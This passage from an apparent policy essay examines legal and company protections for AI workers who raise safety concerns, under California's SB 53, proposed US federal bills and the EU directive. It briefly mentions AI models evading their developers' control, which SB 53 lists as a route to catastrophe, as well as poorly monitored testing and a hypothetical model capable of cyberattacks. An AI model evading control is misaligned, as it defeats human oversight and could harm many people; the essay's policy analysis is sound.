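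AIWI has since worked with Coventry University on a new survey, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. The survey is unusually valuable because people who have never reported anything can take part. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appeared to be public by early December 2026. AIWI does not plan to compare companies, so the report is unlikely to show whether staff speak more freely where reporting channels are better.

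## Whistleblower law and company reporting rules for AI workers

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct. An AI engineer with a safety concern often has no violation to report, because testing a model too quickly or monitoring it badly may be legal.

Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public without identifying any offence. In private companies, protection depends on the industry and the kind of wrongdoing. Federal law protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions, for example, but no equivalent federal law covers AI workers. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's also covers reports of dangers to public health and safety.

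Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, illustrate the gap with an invented case. Testers find they can get a new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company is under pressure from rivals, so it adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee would have any legal recourse if she reported this to a government agency and the company fired her.

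### California's SB 53

California closed part of this gap with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, to report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Others have probably passed it since.

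Any employee can report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself, but only a "covered employee" can report a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a death caused by a model that its developer no longer controls. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but a court could limit the term to the few people who handle catastrophic risks. An engineer on an ordinary product team who discovers a danger probably isn't covered.

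The danger must also be very large. It has to result from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
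- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count as a catastrophe under California's law, however large it is. Under New York's law, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough for protection. A Californian engineer who thinks a fault might injure 20 people or 2,000 has to decide whether she has "reasonable cause" to expect a catastrophe before she knows whether the law protects her.

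A violation of SB 53 may be easier to report than a catastrophic risk, because the employee doesn't have to estimate casualties. The law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and forbids it to mislead the public about whether it does. If the company skips a test that the framework requires, any employee can report that to the authorities. This gives the frameworks legal force, but a company can loosen its framework and so leave its staff with less to report. It must publish its reasons within 30 days of a significant change.

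Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The person who reports a concern gets a monthly update on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least every quarter, except those in which they are accused. The monthly update improves on OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for safety concerns, but a company could still release a model before the first update arrives.

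Nothing in SB 53 stops a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, and that isn't hard if only fifteen people can use the channel. LawAI also noticed that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but "reasonable cause" to sue over retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore follow the company's procedure exactly and have no claim under SB 53 if managers identified and punished her.

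The remedies are stronger. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, an employee only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This would help employees in disputes like those over the dismissals at OpenAI and Figure AI, where most of the evidence was in the company's files. An employee who wins can also recover her legal fees.

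A court can issue an order before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. A fired engineer with $2 million in shares vesting over four years would miss $1 million of vesting during a two-year lawsuit. If the court ordered the company to rehire her while the case continued, her shares would presumably keep vesting.

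The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The possibility of a lawsuit is a better deterrent, but it depends on the employee being willing to sue.

### The amendments of September 2025

Lawmakers narrowed the bill shortly before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The newest text had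 appeared only the week before, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who was eligible. "Illusion" goes too far, because safety staff can now sue in situations where they previously had no claim. But removing contractors was a serious loss, since AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of faults and to run safety evaluations. The argument for favouring safety staff over other employees is stronger, because their reports are likely to be better informed. Even so, deterring a good report could do far more harm than having an official read a badly informed one.

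In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nevertheless welcomed the requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace. A company can instead send every covered employee a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. This costs little and is probably useful, because most insiders in AIWI's early survey didn't know their company had a whistleblowing policy.

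### The federal bills

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill from three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators, would protect a wider group. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties for such a danger. The complaints OpenAI staff had made since 2022 about the risk of theft would fit the security provision well.

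A worker could report to regulators, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to act, but not to the press. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

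In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but object to the words "appropriately respond". Under that wording, a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could point to almost any response as a defence. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Without that change, an engineer who reported a breach of SB 53 might have to rely on California law alone.

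One proposal would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the company can show otherwise. This would help an engineer who rarely complains, but it would work less well for a head of safety, who raises concerns so often that any dismissal would fall within 90 days of one. To rebut the presumption, the company would need good records of its reasons.

Three other bills would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None of the four was law in early December 2026.

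| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main change for a worker with a concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025 and sent to a Senate committee; senators proposed nearly identical text for the annual defence bill in June 2026 | A right to report dangers that break no law |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 and since revised | A regulator that can restrict a model in an emergency |
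| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | A regulator that must approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, lists no employee protections. An earlier draft from the same two lead sponsors included some, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had also helped introduce the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so the sponsors may have meant to leave employee protections to that bill.

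The July version would also have barred states from imposing their own rules on how AI companies publish safety information and report incidents. That could have weakened protection for California's whistleblowers even if the section that protects them stayed the same, because companies would no longer have had state duties in these areas for workers to report them for violating. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

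Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025 that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act seemed as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. It had support from both parties and little opposition from industry, since a company can comply by not punishing whistleblowers. By December 2026, Congress had little time left to pass the bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

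### Protection in the European Union

European law, as written, is broader. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It protects employees, former employees, the self-employed, and workers at contractors and suppliers. LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, it also protects family members, which matters when both partners work in the same industry.

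The directive requires a company to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the person who made the report then suffers harm at work, the company must prove that it had proper grounds for the action that caused it. The directive also protects people who go public, but usually only if official channels have failed or the danger to the public is imminent.

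European law still protects workers only if they report a breach of the law or conduct that defeats its purpose. This is less of an obstacle than in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to address a danger may itself be a breach. However, the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when many of the concerns at OpenAI arose. An engineer employed in San Francisco would also usually have to rely on American law.

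### What the companies promise

A company's own rules can cover more concerns than the law does. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy accepts any safety concern, without the law's threshold of 50 casualties, while Anthropic's anonymous channel is for breaches of its safety framework. But each company can change its rules, and it investigates complaints about itself.

If every company published its whistleblowing policy, as AIWI's campaign demands, outsiders could compare the policies but would still not know whether companies follow them. No leading AI company appears to publish how many safety concerns it receives, how long it takes to answer them, how often they lead it to change a decision, or how many of the people who raised them still work there a year later. Companies reasonably worry that small numbers could identify people. If one reported two concerns and one dismissal, colleagues could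 easily guess who was involved. Figures covering several years would reduce that risk.

The first figures may come from California, where from January 2027 the Attorney General must report every year on disclosures by covered employees, using anonymized, combined data. These reports will not cover concerns raised only inside companies.

### Four situations

The table shows how these laws apply to four situations. "California law" means SB 53 and section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects reports of legal violations. "Federal bill" means the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as introduced.

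| Situation | California law | Federal bill, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee emails executives that testing is poorly monitored | SB 53 protects covered employees who reasonably fear a catastrophe; section 1102.5 protects anyone who reasonably believes the company is breaking its framework | Protects employees who report a failure to respond to a specific danger | Protects workers if the lapse breaches the AI Act |
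| An employee objects to a product launch | Same tests as above; many objections would fail both | Protects warnings of a specific danger, but not a general disagreement | Protects workers if the launch would breach the AI Act |
| A leaver gets a non-disparagement agreement | The agreement can't block protected reports, but can restrict other criticism | A leaver can't sign away the right to report, but gets no right to speak publicly | A leaver can't sign away the right to report, or to go public in limited cases |
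| A contractor reports a danger | No protection unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Protects the contractor, but probably not the staff of an outside evaluator | Protects contractors and their staff if the danger breaches the AI Act |

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring were in the first situation. SB 53 includes a model evading its developer's control as one route to catastrophe, but the employees would have needed reason to fear harm on the scale that the law requires. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that, although the legal test is what they could reasonably have believed beforehand. Under the federal bill, OpenAI could have argued that it had responded, because the executives wrote back. Even if the employees had been fully protected, the executives could still have refused their request.

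In Bullock and Arnold's example, an employee objects to the launch of a model because of its hacking ability. SB 53 doesn't treat that ability as a catastrophic risk, because the damage would be below $1 billion and a person would be directing the attack. A good lawyer might therefore tell her to report instead that the company had misled the public, which SB 53 covers if the false statements concerned its safety framework or a catastrophic risk. Ryan Beiermeister's objection to ChatGPT's "adult mode" would have been even harder to fit into SB 53. The federal bill might have protected her if she had warned of a specific danger to children.

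Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI publicly, but neither the Californian law nor the federal bill would have given him that freedom. The bill forbids punishing people for making a disclosure. Refusing to sign a contract isn't a disclosure, so the bill might not have stopped OpenAI from threatening his vested equity. He could have signed, kept his equity and still gone to a regulator, if he had known the agreement couldn't prevent him from doing so. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to ban agreements that discourage protected reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports to the SEC.

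Contractors are the easiest group for lawmakers to add, but they need to word the protection carefully. An evaluator who tests a model for an outside organisation usually has no contract with the AI company, so the federal bill might not protect her from retaliation by that company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, had a similar gap. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law to close this gap.

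### What each remedy changes

The remedies affect different parts of the decision rule.

| Part of the rule | Remedies that change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being heard (p) | Monthly updates, reports to directors, a regulator that can block a model | Updates and reports don't oblige anyone to act, and the regulator doesn't exist yet |
| Chance of retaliation (r) | Anonymous channels, the burden of proof on companies, fines | Colleagues may guess who spoke, and California's fine is tiny |
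| Loss from retaliation (L) | Reinstatement, double back pay, court orders during a lawsuit | The treatment of unvested shares is uncertain |

The last weakness is serious for AI workers. Suppose layoffs have raised r to 0.15, as in the original example, and the $1 million loss is $250,000 in pay and $750,000 in shares. If the person has a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit, double back pay is worth $250,000 on average. That cuts L to $750,000 and the total cost of speaking to $122,500, which is still more than the $100,000 benefit. If a win also restored the shares, the cost would fall to $66,250 and the person would speak.

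Another weakness of the federal bill is that it doesn't protect workers' immigration status. Gitau and colleagues would add this protection, because an engineer on a visa who loses their job has about 60 days to find a new sponsor and can't wait 180 days for the Labor Department to act.

### Paying people to report

The SEC pays whistleblowers rewards that go beyond making up for their losses. When a person's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person 10–30% of what it collects. Bullock and Arnold report that it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each, though a few very large awards account for much of the total. An AI worker can qualify only if the concern involves a breach of securities law, such as misleading investors about safety.

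One objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. The SEC pays only after a successful case, so an invented report earns nothing, but sending in a speculative one takes little effort. The SEC received roughly 25,000 tips in 2024. A new AI regulator with a handful of experts would struggle to sort through a small fraction of that number.

Rewards could also encourage people to copy secret files, and a government office that held many technical secrets would be a target for spies. Bullock and Arnold worry that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand secrets to competitors, so they approve of the federal bill's limits on who can receive a report. SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. These measures protect fairly well against careless leaks, but less well against theft from the government.

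A skeptic might worry more about how whistleblower awards affect trust in AI research than in banking, because researchers need to discuss ambiguous results frankly. If one member of a team could earn millions by reporting the others, people might put less in writing. An award based on the size of the penalty also gives people a reason to wait until the harm gets worse. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay and counts it in a person's favour if they used the company's own reporting channels, but it can't prevent the loss of trust between colleagues.

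Rewards seem to have brought out more reports of healthcare fraud, so they are worth trying where AI companies break the law. They would do much less to expose dangers that break no law, because there would be no penalty to share. Even SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would pay a whistleblower only $300,000 at the SEC's top rate, less than a quarter of the $1.25 million in unvested shares that an engineer might lose. Guaranteeing those shares would help more people speak up and give nobody a reason to invent or delay a report.

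### The release date and the rival remain

None of these whistleblower laws, company policies or awards removes a release date or a rival. If the law worked so well that r fell to zero, speaking would cost only the $10,000 in time and standing. Even if a fixed date had cut p to 0.1 and a rival had cut b to $250,000, the expected benefit would be $25,000, so the person would speak, but with only a one in ten chance of changing the decision.

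Binding rules for every developer would address competitive pressure directly. If the MONITOR Act became law, a company that delayed a model for safety would know that its rivals also needed approval before releasing theirs. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations asked senators for mandatory safety standards and independent audits as a minimum (ARI, 2026). They listed whistleblower protections among the further measures that deserved attention.
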